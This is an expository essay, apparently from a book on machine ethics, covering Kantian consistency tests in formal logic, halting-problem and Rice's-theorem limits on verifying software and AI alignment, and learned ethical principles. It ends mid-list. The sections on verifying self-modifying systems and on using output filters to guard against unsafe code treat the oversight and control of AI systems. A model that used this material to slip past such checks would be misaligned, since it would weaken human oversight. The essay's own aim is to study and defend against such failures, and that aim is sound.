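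In November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a 17-million-line proof found with AI. AI makes proofs easier to find, but it does not change which problems are undecidable.

With large theories, provers usually select a few premises that look relevant before they start searching. In the data-protection experiments, Benzmüller and colleagues limited the selection to 20 facts and the search to 20 seconds. If a robot with millions of formulas works this way, the selection may leave out the one premise needed to prove an action forbidden. A robot that acts unless it finds a prohibition would then go ahead. One that requires proof of permission would probably still hold back, unless the remaining premises proved the action permissible.

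## Consistency tests as the moral axiom in Kantian systems

People wrote the moral rules in Asimov's First Law and the doctrine of double effect before any prover used them. In 1785, Immanuel Kant published the *Formula of Universal Law*, a single principle that might generate such rules. It applies to *maxims*, which state what someone will do and for what purpose, such as "To get money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan". People may act on a maxim only if they can also will, without contradiction, that everyone act on it. The false promise seems to fail this test, because nobody would believe promises to repay if everyone who needed money made false ones.

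The guard robot's designers wrote its rules first and then checked them for contradictions. A program using Kant's formula would instead derive its rules from the check. It would turn a maxim into a universal law, search for a contradiction, and forbid the maxim if it found one. The consistency test would be the theory's only moral axiom, and the other axioms would be factual.

### What the contradiction is

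Kant describes two ways a maxim can fail the test. A *contradiction in conception* arises if the maxim is not conceivable as a universal law. A *contradiction in the will* arises if it is conceivable as one but no rational person could will it, as with a maxim of never helping anyone. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares three readings of the contradiction in conception.

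On the logical reading, the act itself becomes impossible if everyone does it. If everyone in need made false promises, promising would die out, and then nobody could make a false promise. This test works for acts that depend on a practice, but killing remains possible however many people do it. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills a child that cries more than average at night, so that she can sleep. A world where all such mothers do this is horrible but conceivable.

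On the teleological reading, acts and instincts have natural purposes. Kant argues this way against suicide when he says that self-love exists to preserve life, so a law of ending one's life out of self-love would defeat that purpose. But someone who wants to die need not care about that purpose.

Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which universalizing the maxim would defeat the agent's own purpose. A false promise gets someone a loan only because most promises are honest. The liar therefore wills that promises work, in order to use one, and also wills a world where they don't. Hegel objected that a world without a practice such as leaving deposits contains no contradiction. Korsgaard's answer is that the contradiction arises only for someone who wants to exploit the practice.

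The practical reading also finds a contradiction in some killings. Someone who murders a rival for a job wants to keep the job, but if everyone did this, the murderer could be the next victim. This argument works only if the purpose includes holding the job securely. If the purpose were only the rival's death, universal murder would achieve it. Korsgaard concedes that the practical reading has difficulty with killing out of hatred or revenge, and that it finds no contradiction in suicide to escape misery.

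### Why a bare consistency test forbids too little

In 2005, before anyone had programmed such a test, Powers warned in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that it might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. For example, the universal law "everyone who needs money makes a false promise" is logically consistent, because it has a model with one person, Karli, who needs money, makes a false promise and gets the money. The contradiction appears only if the theory also contains facts about trust, and Powers suggested adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules.

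*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2011), first published in 2006, considers three ways a machine could use the formula. *Mere consistency* derives verdicts on single maxims by straightforward deduction. *Commonsense practical reasoning* allows exceptions, such as breaking a promise to meet a friend in order to help an accident victim. *Coherence* tests each new maxim against the machine's existing maxims, much as people revise their beliefs when they learn something new. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, match these with deontic logic, Reiter's default logic and belief revision. They note that Powers's proposals stayed abstract and that it is unclear how a machine would update its system of maxims.

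Harry Gensler's *Formal Ethics* (1996) treats consistency as only part of morality. Its axioms require people to be consistent, to judge similar cases alike, to act on their moral beliefs, and to take the necessary means to their ends. They forbid certain combinations of beliefs, aims and actions rather than prescribing particular acts. Suppose a nurse thinks it is fine to read a colleague's medical records but wrong for the colleague to read the nurse's in exactly similar circumstances. These views are inconsistent, and the nurse could resolve the inconsistency by condemning both acts or approving of both. A robot with only these axioms could detect the inconsistency but could not determine which judgment to change.

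### Adding facts, goals and reasons

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, test *action plans*, which pair an act with the agent's reasons for it. For a shoplifter, the reasons might be "I would like a new watch" and "I can get away with stealing one". A plan passes if the agent can rationally believe it is physically possible for the reasons to apply to the agent while the agent and everyone else to whom they apply act on them. The shoplifter can't rationally believe this, because if everyone with these reasons stole watches, the shop would lock its watches up and nobody could get away with stealing one.

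Hooker and Kim write this test in a quantified modal logic and add two principles, one protecting autonomy and one about maximizing utility. They regard the programmer, not the machine, as the agent who must satisfy the principles. People also supply the facts and identify the plans.

Kant's *formula of humanity* forbids treating anyone merely as a means. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) applies it to models in which designers list the possible actions, their consequences, the agent's goals, and whom each action or consequence helps or harms. On the paper's narrower reading, someone is treated as a means if they are affected by something that helps to bring about a goal. On its broader reading, being affected by any direct consequence is enough. Someone is treated as an end if at least one goal benefits them and none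 harms them. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

In one of Bentzen and Lindner's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers only because seeing Alice happy will make Celia happy. This is impermissible, although everyone benefits, because Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals. If the designers add her happiness to his goals, the gift becomes permissible. Bob's false promise to repay Alice $100 is impermissible because it harms her and his goal does not benefit her. The formula permits Bob to let Alice drown, since he isn't using her. Bentzen and Lindner therefore add a principle requiring agents to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people.

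Their program always returns a verdict because each model has finitely many yes-or-no variables and no causal loops, so it can calculate their values. But it evaluates only the model it is given, in which the designers have already decided whom each action harms and what the agent wants.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) returns to the universal law and adds it as an axiom to a deontic logic with conditional duties. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, and the axiom prohibits any maxim that would not be effective if everyone acted on it. The implementation takes about 100 lines of code in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and helps to find them. The model finder Nitpick found a model of the logic with the axiom added, which proves it consistent.

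Singh uses the program to distinguish lies from jokes, assuming that a lie, unlike a joke, achieves its goal only if somebody believes it. Singh also assumes that if everyone utters the same falsehood, nobody will believe it. The program then proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

The axiom applies only to *well-formed* maxims, because Singh found that it is inconsistent without this restriction. The restriction is meant to exclude maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", whose circumstances (C) already contain the act (A) and the goal (G). As printed, however, it seems to exclude far more, because it requires ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A) to be true in every world. If → is the ordinary "if … then", this means that the circumstances hold in every world, the goal is never achieved, and the agent never acts. "If everyone acted on this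 maxim, it would not be effective" is then trivially true, since the agent never acts on it, and the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, including those about joking. The proof that joking is permissible would have contradictory premises. Requiring only that C does not *necessarily* imply G or A would avoid this.

### Olson's logic of maxims

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds a logic around the practical reading. It adds these expressions to first-order logic:

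- **Does(a, b)**: agent a does action b.
- **Wills(a, p)**: agent a wills that p be true.
- **Causes(p, q)**: doing or omitting something, p, causes q.
- **For(p, q)**: the agent does or omits something, p, for the purpose q. This is the form of a maxim.

The operators for permissible, impermissible and obligatory apply only to maxims, so the same act can be permissible for one purpose and impermissible for another. Six rules govern the new expressions:

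| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | p causes q | if p, then q |
| R2 | a wills p | a does not will ¬p |
| R3 | if p, then q | if a wills p, then a wills q |
| R4 | a wills something | whatever willing requires, such as that a is alive |
| R5 | a does p for q | a does p, and a wills q |
| R6 | a does p for q | p causes q |

R6 is stronger than it should be. Olson justifies it on the grounds that rational agents must *take* their acts to be causes of their purposes, but the rule makes the acts actual causes. Together with R1 and R5, it implies that whoever acts for a purpose achieves it. If a nurse gives a patient a drug to save their life and the patient dies, the rules imply that the nurse did not act for that purpose.

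Olson's procedure turns a maxim into a universal law by replacing its names with variables. The variables for the agent and anyone named in the purpose are quantified with "every", and those for anyone named only in the act with "some". Suppose Karli plans to make a false promise to Jan in order to have travel money. The universal law is "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone".

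The permissibility rule adds two suppositions to the background facts: that Karli wills the universal law and that she wills to act on her maxim. The maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows. A default rule makes a maxim impermissible if it cannot be proved permissible.

### The false promise

The proof that Karli's maxim is impermissible uses three background facts:

- **B1**: Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
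- **B2**: Promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the other party believes the promise.
- **B3**: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

It can be set out like this:

1. Karli wills that everyone who wills to have travel money make a false promise. (supposition)
2. Karli wills that someone make a false promise. (from line 1, by B1 and R3)
3. Karli wills that nobody believe promises to repay. (from line 2, by B3 and R3)
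4. Karli wills that her false promise to Jan not cause her to have travel money. (from line 3, by B2 and R3)
5. Karli wills to act on her maxim. (supposition)
6. Karli wills that her false promise to Jan cause her to have travel money. (from line 5, by R6 and R3)
7. Karli does not will that her false promise to Jan cause her to have travel money. (from line 4, by R2)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other.

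Olson treats murder similarly. Karli wants to murder Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and hold it securely. Since her purpose mentions Jan, the universal law is that everyone who wants to be securely hired over another candidate murders that candidate. Somebody wants to be hired over Karli, so in the imagined world that person murders her. Murdering Jan therefore does not get Karli a secure job.

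Suppose Karli plans never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without some help. If everyone who wants leisure refuses to help, Karli does not survive, but R4 requires her to be alive in order to will anything. The contradiction is with this requirement rather than with her purpose. Olson classifies it as a contradiction in the will, which yields an *imperfect* duty to help some people sometimes. False promises and murder lead to contradictions in conception, which yield *perfect* duties never to do these things for the purposes in question.

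Olson defines a maxim as obligatory if omitting the act for the same purpose is impermissible. Since Karli may not refuse all help for the sake of leisure, she must help someone *for the sake of leisure*. This odd duty can also be impermissible. If the theory states that helping others does not give the helper leisure, the maxim of helping for leisure also leads to a contradiction, because R6 implies that whoever helps for the sake of leisure gets leisure by helping. Helping for leisure would then be both obligatory and forbidden. SDL's axiom D rules this out, but Olson's definitions do not. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* rejects the underlying inference, arguing that a failed test does not create a duty to adopt the opposite maxim.

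### Permission without a proof

Olson's test can confirm prohibitions more easily than permissions, because a maxim is permissible only if no contradiction follows, and in first-order logic no program can confirm this in every case. Olson judges that a surgeon may cut a willing patient to save the patient's life, on the plausible but unproved grounds that universalizing this maxim would produce no contradiction.

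A consistency test can also permit a maxim because the theory lacks a relevant fact. If Karli's theory lacks B3, the proof against false promises fails, and the maxim may pass. The default rule does not prevent this, because a maxim counts as provably permissible whenever the facts yield no contradiction. A robot with no facts about trust could therefore be permitted to lie for money.

Olson leaves models, which could confirm some permissions, to future work and does not prove that the rules themselves are consistent, though a proof is fairly easy. Suppose "a wills p" is read as p, "p causes q" as "if p, then q", and "a does p for q" as "p and q", and every agent is alive and has whatever else willing requires. Each of the six rules then leads only from truths to truths, so they cannot prove a contradiction. Consistency is an easy test to pass here, as it is for SDL, since the six rules allow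 even this model, in which agents will exactly what is true.

### Willing every truth

R3 comes close to forcing this result. Olson explains it by saying that whoever wills something wills everything that it entails. But the false-promise proof also applies R3 to B1, B2 and B3, which are facts about Karli's world and not laws of logic. If R3 applies to any fact, the following derivation works for every p and q:

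1. Karli wills p. (supposition)
2. q (a fact)
3. If p, then q. (from line 2)
4. Karli wills q. (from lines 1 and 3, by R3)

Line 3 follows because a conditional with a true "then" part is true. Anyone who wills anything therefore wills every truth, including that a stranger has a broken leg.

This makes nearly all ordinary maxims impermissible. Suppose Jan has fallen, and Karli plans to give her a hand so she can stand up.

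1. Karli wills to act on her maxim. (supposition)
2. If Karli acts on her maxim, Jan is standing. (by R5, R6 and R1)
3. Karli wills that Jan be standing. (from lines 1 and 2, by R3)
4. Jan is not standing. (a fact)
5. If Karli acts on her maxim, Jan is not standing. (from line 4)
6. Karli wills that Jan not be standing. (from lines 1 and 5, by R3)
7. Karli does not will that Jan not be standing. (from line 3, by R2)

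Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so Karli is not permitted to help Jan up. The derivation does not use the universal law, and it works for any maxim whose purpose is not yet achieved. The surgeon's maxim is therefore impermissible if the patient's life is not yet saved. Refusing to help Jan, for the same purpose, is impermissible too, so by Olson's definition helping her is both impermissible and obligatory.

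Adding times to the language would help, since "Jan is standing at 12:05" does not contradict "Jan is not standing at 12:00". But it would not stop Karli from willing every fact in her theory. This mistake resembles applying necessitation to facts in SDL, which turns broken duties into contradictions.

The obvious repair, restricting R3 to conditionals that are provable without background facts, lets Karli help Jan because line 6 no longer follows from line 5. But it also breaks the false-promise proof, in which lines 2, 3 and 4 each apply R3 to a background fact. Karli can then consistently will a world where everyone who needs money makes false promises and people still believe them. The test again forbids little more than self-contradictory maxims, as Powers feared.

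A less strict repair lets R3 also use selected laws that hold in every world Karli can imagine. If B2 and B3 are such laws, her maxim is again impermissible, but for the wrong reason, because the derivation still does not use the universal law. Acting on the maxim means making a false promise (R5). Nobody then believes promises to repay (B3), so her promise does not get her the money (B2), which contradicts R6. One false promise is enough, because B3 implies that a single liar anywhere destroys all trust in promises.

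B3 is false. Olson acknowledges that the practice of promising survives occasional broken promises, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most". A weaker law, closer to the one Singh assumes about lies, works better: if everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. Line 3 of the proof then follows directly from line 1, so B1 is no longer needed and the proof is valid. The proof now depends on the universal law, because one false promise does not destroy belief in promises as long as someone else who wants travel money stays honest.

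Besides laws, the murder proof relies on the fact that somebody wants to be hired over Karli. The designers would have to keep this fact in the imagined world and drop others, such as the fact that nobody is trying to murder her. A world where everyone murders their rivals would differ from the real one in many ways, although Olson writes that the imagined world differs only in the universal law. Kant's formula does not specify which facts to keep, so the designers have to choose, and their choice can determine the verdict.

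### Describing the act

In Millgram's account, the test begins by identifying the maxim, but people can describe the same act in many ways. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes because trust would survive if only people called John Doe lied. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims partly to prevent such tailoring, but people can tailor purposes as well. Suppose Karli makes a false promise to get money to visit her aunt on the aunt's ninetieth birthday. Too few people have that purpose for their false promises to destroy trust, so her maxim passes under the weaker law about promises, and only the implausible B3 would still forbid it.

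Hooker and Kim try to exclude reasons tailored to pass the test by requiring an action plan to be *maximal*, meaning as general as possible while still describing the agent's actual reasoning. In their example, an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with the boss turns on the siren. The driver could cite that appointment as the reason, and the plan would then apply rarely enough to pass. But if the driver would also use the siren when late to pick up the children, the real reason is the importance of being on time. The plan based on that reason fails because the city would crack down if every ambulance driver followed it.

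This requires knowing what the driver would do in other situations, which is why Hooker and Kim leave it to people to identify plans. It also addresses only reasons that are too narrow, whereas a description of an act can be too broad. In Olson's example, someone accurately describes the murder of Jan as "Karli destroys a collection of cells". In the universal law, the particular cells become "some collection of cells", so everyone who wants a job over a rival destroys some cells, which they could do by peeling an orange. This law does not imply that anyone murders Karli, so the contradiction does not arise. Olson concedes that the maxim may then count as permissible, and that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment.

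## Undecidable facts about programs and consequences

Even if everyone agrees on how to describe an act, a robot may be unable to establish the facts that determine whether it is right. Suppose a robot is holding an engineer in custody while it checks software she wrote for a railway switch. Its code has two rules:

- If the software is safe, the robot ought to release the engineer.
- If the software is not safe, the robot ought to keep her in custody.

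These rules are consistent, cover both cases, and belong to SDL, which is decidable. Once the robot knows whether the software is safe, it can derive its duty in a single step of modus ponens. But no algorithm can determine for every piece of software whether it is safe.

### The halting problem

The *halting problem* asks whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. Turing's work of 1936 implies that no algorithm answers this correctly for all programs and inputs. The proof is short:

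1. Suppose there is such an algorithm, H. For any program and input, it correctly answers "halts" or "does not halt".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H answers "halts", D loops forever. If H answers "does not halt", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, H answered "does not halt" and was wrong. If D loops forever, H answered "halts" and was also wrong.

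Either way H makes a mistake, so no such algorithm exists. The halting problem is semi-decidable, because if a program stops, running it will eventually show that. But as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out, no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never stop.

*Rice's theorem* (1953) extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property for all programs. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a program ever outputs the letter X. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program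 is written, such as how many instructions it has.

The proof for harmful outputs shows how the theorem works. Given any program P and input i, we can write a new program that runs P on i without displaying anything and then, if P halts, outputs something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when P halts on i. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem.

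An ethical code that ranks actions by their outcomes has the same difficulty whenever an action starts a program, because the outcome depends on what the program does.

### The engineer and the switch

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes an engineer who has a history of trying to send trolleys into groups of workers but seems to have reformed. She delivers an automatic control for the switch, hands over its source code and waits in custody. If the software would never direct a train onto a track closed for repairs, the robot must release her and let her install it. If some sequence of signals would make it do so, she must stay in custody.

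The robot has all the relevant information, nothing depends on chance, and exactly one choice is right, but no algorithm makes the right choice in every instance. The robot could simulate the software on more and more sequences of signals. This would eventually expose malicious software, but if the software is safe, the search never ends and an innocent engineer stays in custody forever. A faster computer would not help, because Englert and colleagues set no deadline.

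In a stronger version, the engineer also promises that her software runs in *linear time*: for some known number c, it finishes within c·n + c steps on every input of length n. The software then has no infinite loops, and the robot can find out what it does on any single input. But there are infinitely many inputs. For any program B and input y, the engineer could have written software that works like this:

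1. Receive a sequence of n signals.
2. Simulate the first n steps of B on y.
3. If B stops within those steps, direct the train onto the closed track.
4. Otherwise, set the switch correctly.

This software runs in linear time and is malicious if and only if B halts on y. A robot that could always recognize malicious linear-time software could therefore solve the halting problem. Testing is not enough either, because if B stops after five million steps, the software works perfectly on every sequence of fewer than five million signals.

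The proof assumes that sequences can be arbitrarily long and that the software has enough memory to process them. A real controller has limited memory, so a checker could in principle decide the question by going through every possible state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so checking them all is infeasible.

### The drone that might never decide

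Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a much broader conclusion from the halting problem. In his example, a military drone is about to strike an airbase when civilians gather nearby. The drone begins to reconsider, but its reasoning might never end, and it would then carry out the strike without having decided to. The argument has four premises:

- A moral agent must reach a decision in every situation, within the time available.
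- If a machine learned its moral principles from data, people cannot tell by inspecting it whether it will always decide.
- Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can tell either.
- A human operator would always decide, even if only to continue.

Passamonti concludes that machines that learn their principles from data cannot be moral agents. He leaves open whether the same is true of machines with programmed rules.

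The premise about the checking machine is true only if the machine has to work for every possible drone. The halting problem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular drone always decides. Engineers can make the proof easy by adding a timer that aborts the strike if the drone has not decided after two seconds.

It is often easy to show that a learned system halts. In an earlier version of their paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that a feed-forward neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always halts. A language model might keep producing text indefinitely, but developers cap the length of its output. If an agent calls the model repeatedly, developers also need to limit the number of calls. A first-order theorem prover that reasons from explicit rules is more likely to search forever than the learned systems Passamonti has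 in mind.

A timer guarantees that the drone will decide, but it may decide badly. Passamonti could object that aborting a strike because time ran out is not moral reasoning. That may be right, but the objection concerns how the drone decides and does not depend on the halting problem. The premise about human operators is also doubtful, since people sometimes freeze or fall asleep.

### Morality with a deadline

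Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, thinks others have concluded too much from Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used to argue that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine will harm people. Fox replies that the theorem covers only what a program outputs, whereas being moral plausibly also requires being fast enough. In his example, an autonomous bus carrying schoolchildren has less than a second to avoid driving off a cliff. A program that finds the best maneuver a minute later is useless, even though a faster program would produce the same output. If morality includes a time limit, Rice's theorem does not apply to it, and Fox considers it an open question whether an algorithm could recognize all moral machines.

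Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle this question, but the linear-time switch shows that a time limit may not make it decidable. Suppose a controller is moral if it always finishes within c·n + c steps and never directs a train onto a closed track. All the software in Englert and colleagues' construction meets this time limit, so an algorithm that recognized every moral controller would solve the halting problem.

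The answer changes if the limit is the same for all inputs. A program that must finish within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, however long its input is. A checker could try every possible beginning of the input, so the question is decidable if the checker can recognize a harmful output. The bus's deadline is this kind of limit if the program starts each decision afresh. If the program has unlimited memory and remembers earlier trips, it can spread a long computation over many decisions, and the question is undecidable again because of the halting problem.

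### When the best action takes too long to find

Even a decidable question may take too long to answer, as with large truth tables. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients. Someone who could imagine the taste of one salad per second would need 34 years to find the best combination. Picking every ingredient that tastes good on its own takes only 30 checks, but may combine ingredients that clash, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. A hospital robot that can take or omit each of 30 measures has the same problem if the measures affect one another.

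Stenseke examines problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Most are *intractable*, meaning the time needed to solve them grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Sources of difficulty include the number of possible plans, uncertainty about causes, other agents' strategies and the resources needed for learning. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

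That conclusion depends on what counts as perfect. Stenseke mainly considers exact solutions, so a machine that finds a nearly optimal plan still fails. He also considers the worst case, which a hospital may never encounter. For some intractable problems, fast algorithms find solutions within a guaranteed distance of the best one. Whether that is close enough is a moral question, since more patients may die under a plan that saves 99% as many as the best one. He also assumes that the machine is a deterministic Turing machine, but this matters less because Turing machines can simulate ordinary computers without much loss of speed.

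*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats ethical theories as efficient strategies for agents with limited computing power. An agent can consider more individuals or reason more deeply about how they affect one another, but it cannot do both without limit. Different theories therefore suit different situations, and none has to be the one true theory. However, efficiency has to be measured against some standard for good decisions, because a robot could save computation by ignoring half its patients.

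### Verifying particular programs

Undecidability rules out a single procedure that determines whether any given program is safe, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. Suppose that in 1990 an engineer had written software that searched for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and misdirected a train only if it found one. Nobody could have proved the software safe until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994, which showed that the search would never find a counterexample.

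Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, accepts that we can decide whether some AI systems comply with ethical norms. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, writes that Rice's theorem prevents systems that verify "aligned" AI from ever giving total guarantees. This is true of a tool that must give an answer for every program, but a proof about one program can cover all its inputs.

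Engineers can also design programs to be easy to verify. Melo and colleagues suggest building AI systems from parts that have been proved safe, or adding a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable one. For the railway, a small separate device could block any command that would send a train onto a closed track. The workers would then be safe whatever the engineer's software does, although the robot still would not have determined whether she is guilty. The designers would have to choose the replacement command carefully. If the switch already points to the closed track, leaving it there would send the train toward the workers, so the device should also be able to stop the train.

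In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a proof about a fixed system may no longer hold once the system modifies itself. No algorithm can determine for every system whether its next modification will preserve its safety. One response is to allow only modifications that come with a new proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, but a system such as a railway switch does not need the ability to rewrite itself arbitrarily.

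### Demanding a proof

The robot could require the engineer to supply a proof instead of looking for one itself. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to submit a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking such a proof is routine, though finding it may be hard.

This policy will reject some safe software. If every safe program had a checkable proof of its safety, and no unsafe program had one, the robot could decide which programs are safe by alternately searching for a proof and for a harmful input. No algorithm can decide this, so any reliable proof system leaves some safe programs without a proof.

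If the robot's theory consists of such a proof system and the two rules about the engineer, it has a gap for these programs. An ordinary rule such as "release her if her software is safe" can make a duty depend on an unprovable sentence, though nobody is likely to do this on purpose.

How much a missing proof matters depends on the decision. If the robot refuses to install the software, the engineer can rewrite it in a form that is easier to verify, but if it refuses to release her, she may spend her life in custody for writing safe software that is hard to analyze. I think a better code would separate these decisions, requiring a proof that software is safe before the robot installs it and evidence that someone meant harm before the robot detains them.

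A proof also shows only that the software meets its specification, which may omit something important. If the specification lists the tracks closed for repairs but not a track where children are playing, the software can meet it and still direct a train at the children.

### Whether people can do better

Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard could always judge the software correctly. The halting problem gives people an advantage only if their judgment exceeds what any computer can do. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that it does, because people can see the truth of certain sentences that a given formal system cannot prove. A common objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

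*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a more limited result. It concerns an AI system, A, that always finishes and never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know". The proof uses a program that runs A to find out whether the program itself halts. The program loops forever if A answers yes and stops otherwise. A cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false, so the program stops. People who assume that A is accurate can therefore prove that the program halts, although A can never give that answer.

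This does not show that people reason better than machines. A second machine that assumed A was accurate could give the same proof, and if A is not accurate, the proof fails for people too. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior. Fox argues that physical systems can compute only what a Turing machine can. If he is right, and human judgment is a physical process in the brain, then no guard could correctly judge every possible switch program either.

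### Duties that depend on evidence

The code could instead make the robot's duties depend on its evidence. Englert and colleagues describe an earlier incident in which the villainess is pulling a lever to send a trolley toward some workers. A bystander can stop her only by shooting her, but does not know that the switch has rusted and will not move. The workers are in no danger, so the bystander ought not to shoot if duties depend on all the facts, but shooting may be justified if duties depend on the available evidence.

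For the engineer, a rule based on evidence might be "release her if a 24-hour search finds no input that makes the software misdirect a train". The robot can always follow this rule, because the search ends after a fixed time. But the rule makes her release depend on whether the search finds a problem, rather than on whether the software is safe. If the software misdirects a train only after five million signals, the search may miss the fault, and the robot may fulfil its duty by releasing her and still make the wrong choice by the original standard.

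The designers also have to define "available evidence". If it includes everything that follows from the source code, the undecidable question returns, because the source code already determines whether the software is malicious. So the definition has to cover only what the robot has worked out. But then a robot that never examines the software has no evidence against anyone and is permitted to release every engineer. The ethical code therefore needs a separate duty to investigate, with a longer search when more lives are at risk.

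## Choosing the axioms and applying them to real situations

A longer search can improve a robot's evidence, but it cannot correct the robot's moral axioms. Suppose a competent adult patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die of an infection without it. A robot nurse can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Two hospitals have each given their robots a code with a single rule:

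- **Hospital A**: if a competent adult refuses a treatment, the robot ought to accept the refusal.
- **Hospital B**: if a treatment would probably save a patient's life, the robot ought not to accept a refusal of it.

Let a mean "the robot accepts the refusal". Together with the facts, the first code entails Oa and the second entails O¬a. Both theories are consistent and, like every finite theory in SDL, decidable. A prover would therefore give the two hospitals valid proofs of opposite conclusions. A consistency check would find a problem only if someone merged the codes, and even then it would not show which rule to drop.

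### Four criteria for an ethical theory

The antibiotic case comes from Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, who think a good ethical theory should meet four criteria:

- **Consistency**: it never classifies the same action in the same circumstances as both right and wrong.
- **Completeness**: it tells people how to act in any ethical dilemma they might face.
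- **Practicality**: people can follow it.
- **Agreement with intuition**: its verdicts match the intuitions of expert ethicists.

Consistency and completeness are logical properties, since they depend only on what follows from the theory. Practicality is partly logical, because it requires both a procedure that reaches a verdict in time and facts that people can obtain. Agreement with intuition is not a logical property, because testing it means asking ethicists. Of the four, only agreement with intuition separates the two hospitals' codes in this case. Anderson and colleagues side with Hospital A, on the grounds that a competent adult has made a fully autonomous decision.

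Their program Jeremy shows how a theory can meet the first three criteria and fail the fourth. It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. For each person affected, the user rates the pleasure from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies each person's two numbers and adds the products. An action that is very likely to delight one person (2 × 0.8) and somewhat likely to annoy another slightly (−1 × 0.5) scores 1.1. The program always has an answer, since it counts tied actions as equally correct. But the theory could permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

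W. D. Ross's theory has the opposite problem. Its seven duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, are intuitively plausible, and a stronger duty can override a weaker one, but Ross gives no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues argue that without such a procedure the theory may fail all four criteria.

### Rules written by experts

Experts can supply the missing procedure by writing rules for a particular workplace. Dyoub and Lisi (2025) do this in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A rule can then refer to a "high" risk to a patient without setting a sharp cut-off. Their method checks the rules for omissions, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy.

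The four checks detect structural errors, such as a rule with a condition that no other rule or fact could ever establish. But if an expert wrote that a high risk to the patient calls for no action, the rule could pass all four.

### Principles learned from cases

Experts often find it easier to judge a case than to state a rule. Anderson and colleagues therefore built MedEthEx, a program that learns how to weigh duties when patients refuse treatment. This dilemma has 18 possible cases, and MedEthEx learned a principle from four of them that covered the rest.

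*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extends the method to other kinds of dilemma. In this program, a *feature* is anything ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and an integer records how far it is present or absent. Each feature comes with a *duty* to maximize or minimize it. The program represents an action as a list of numbers, one for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

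The main example is a car that can take over from its driver. In case 1, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should leave the driver in control. In case 2, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, so the car should take over.

| | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: leave the driver in control (better) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
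| Case 1: take over | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Case 2: take over (better) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

GenEth learns from the differences. For each case it also creates a negative example by reversing the signs, which represents the wrong answer. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a rule that covers every positive example and no negative one:

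1. It starts with minimum differences of (−2, −2, −2). Every example meets these, including the negative ones.
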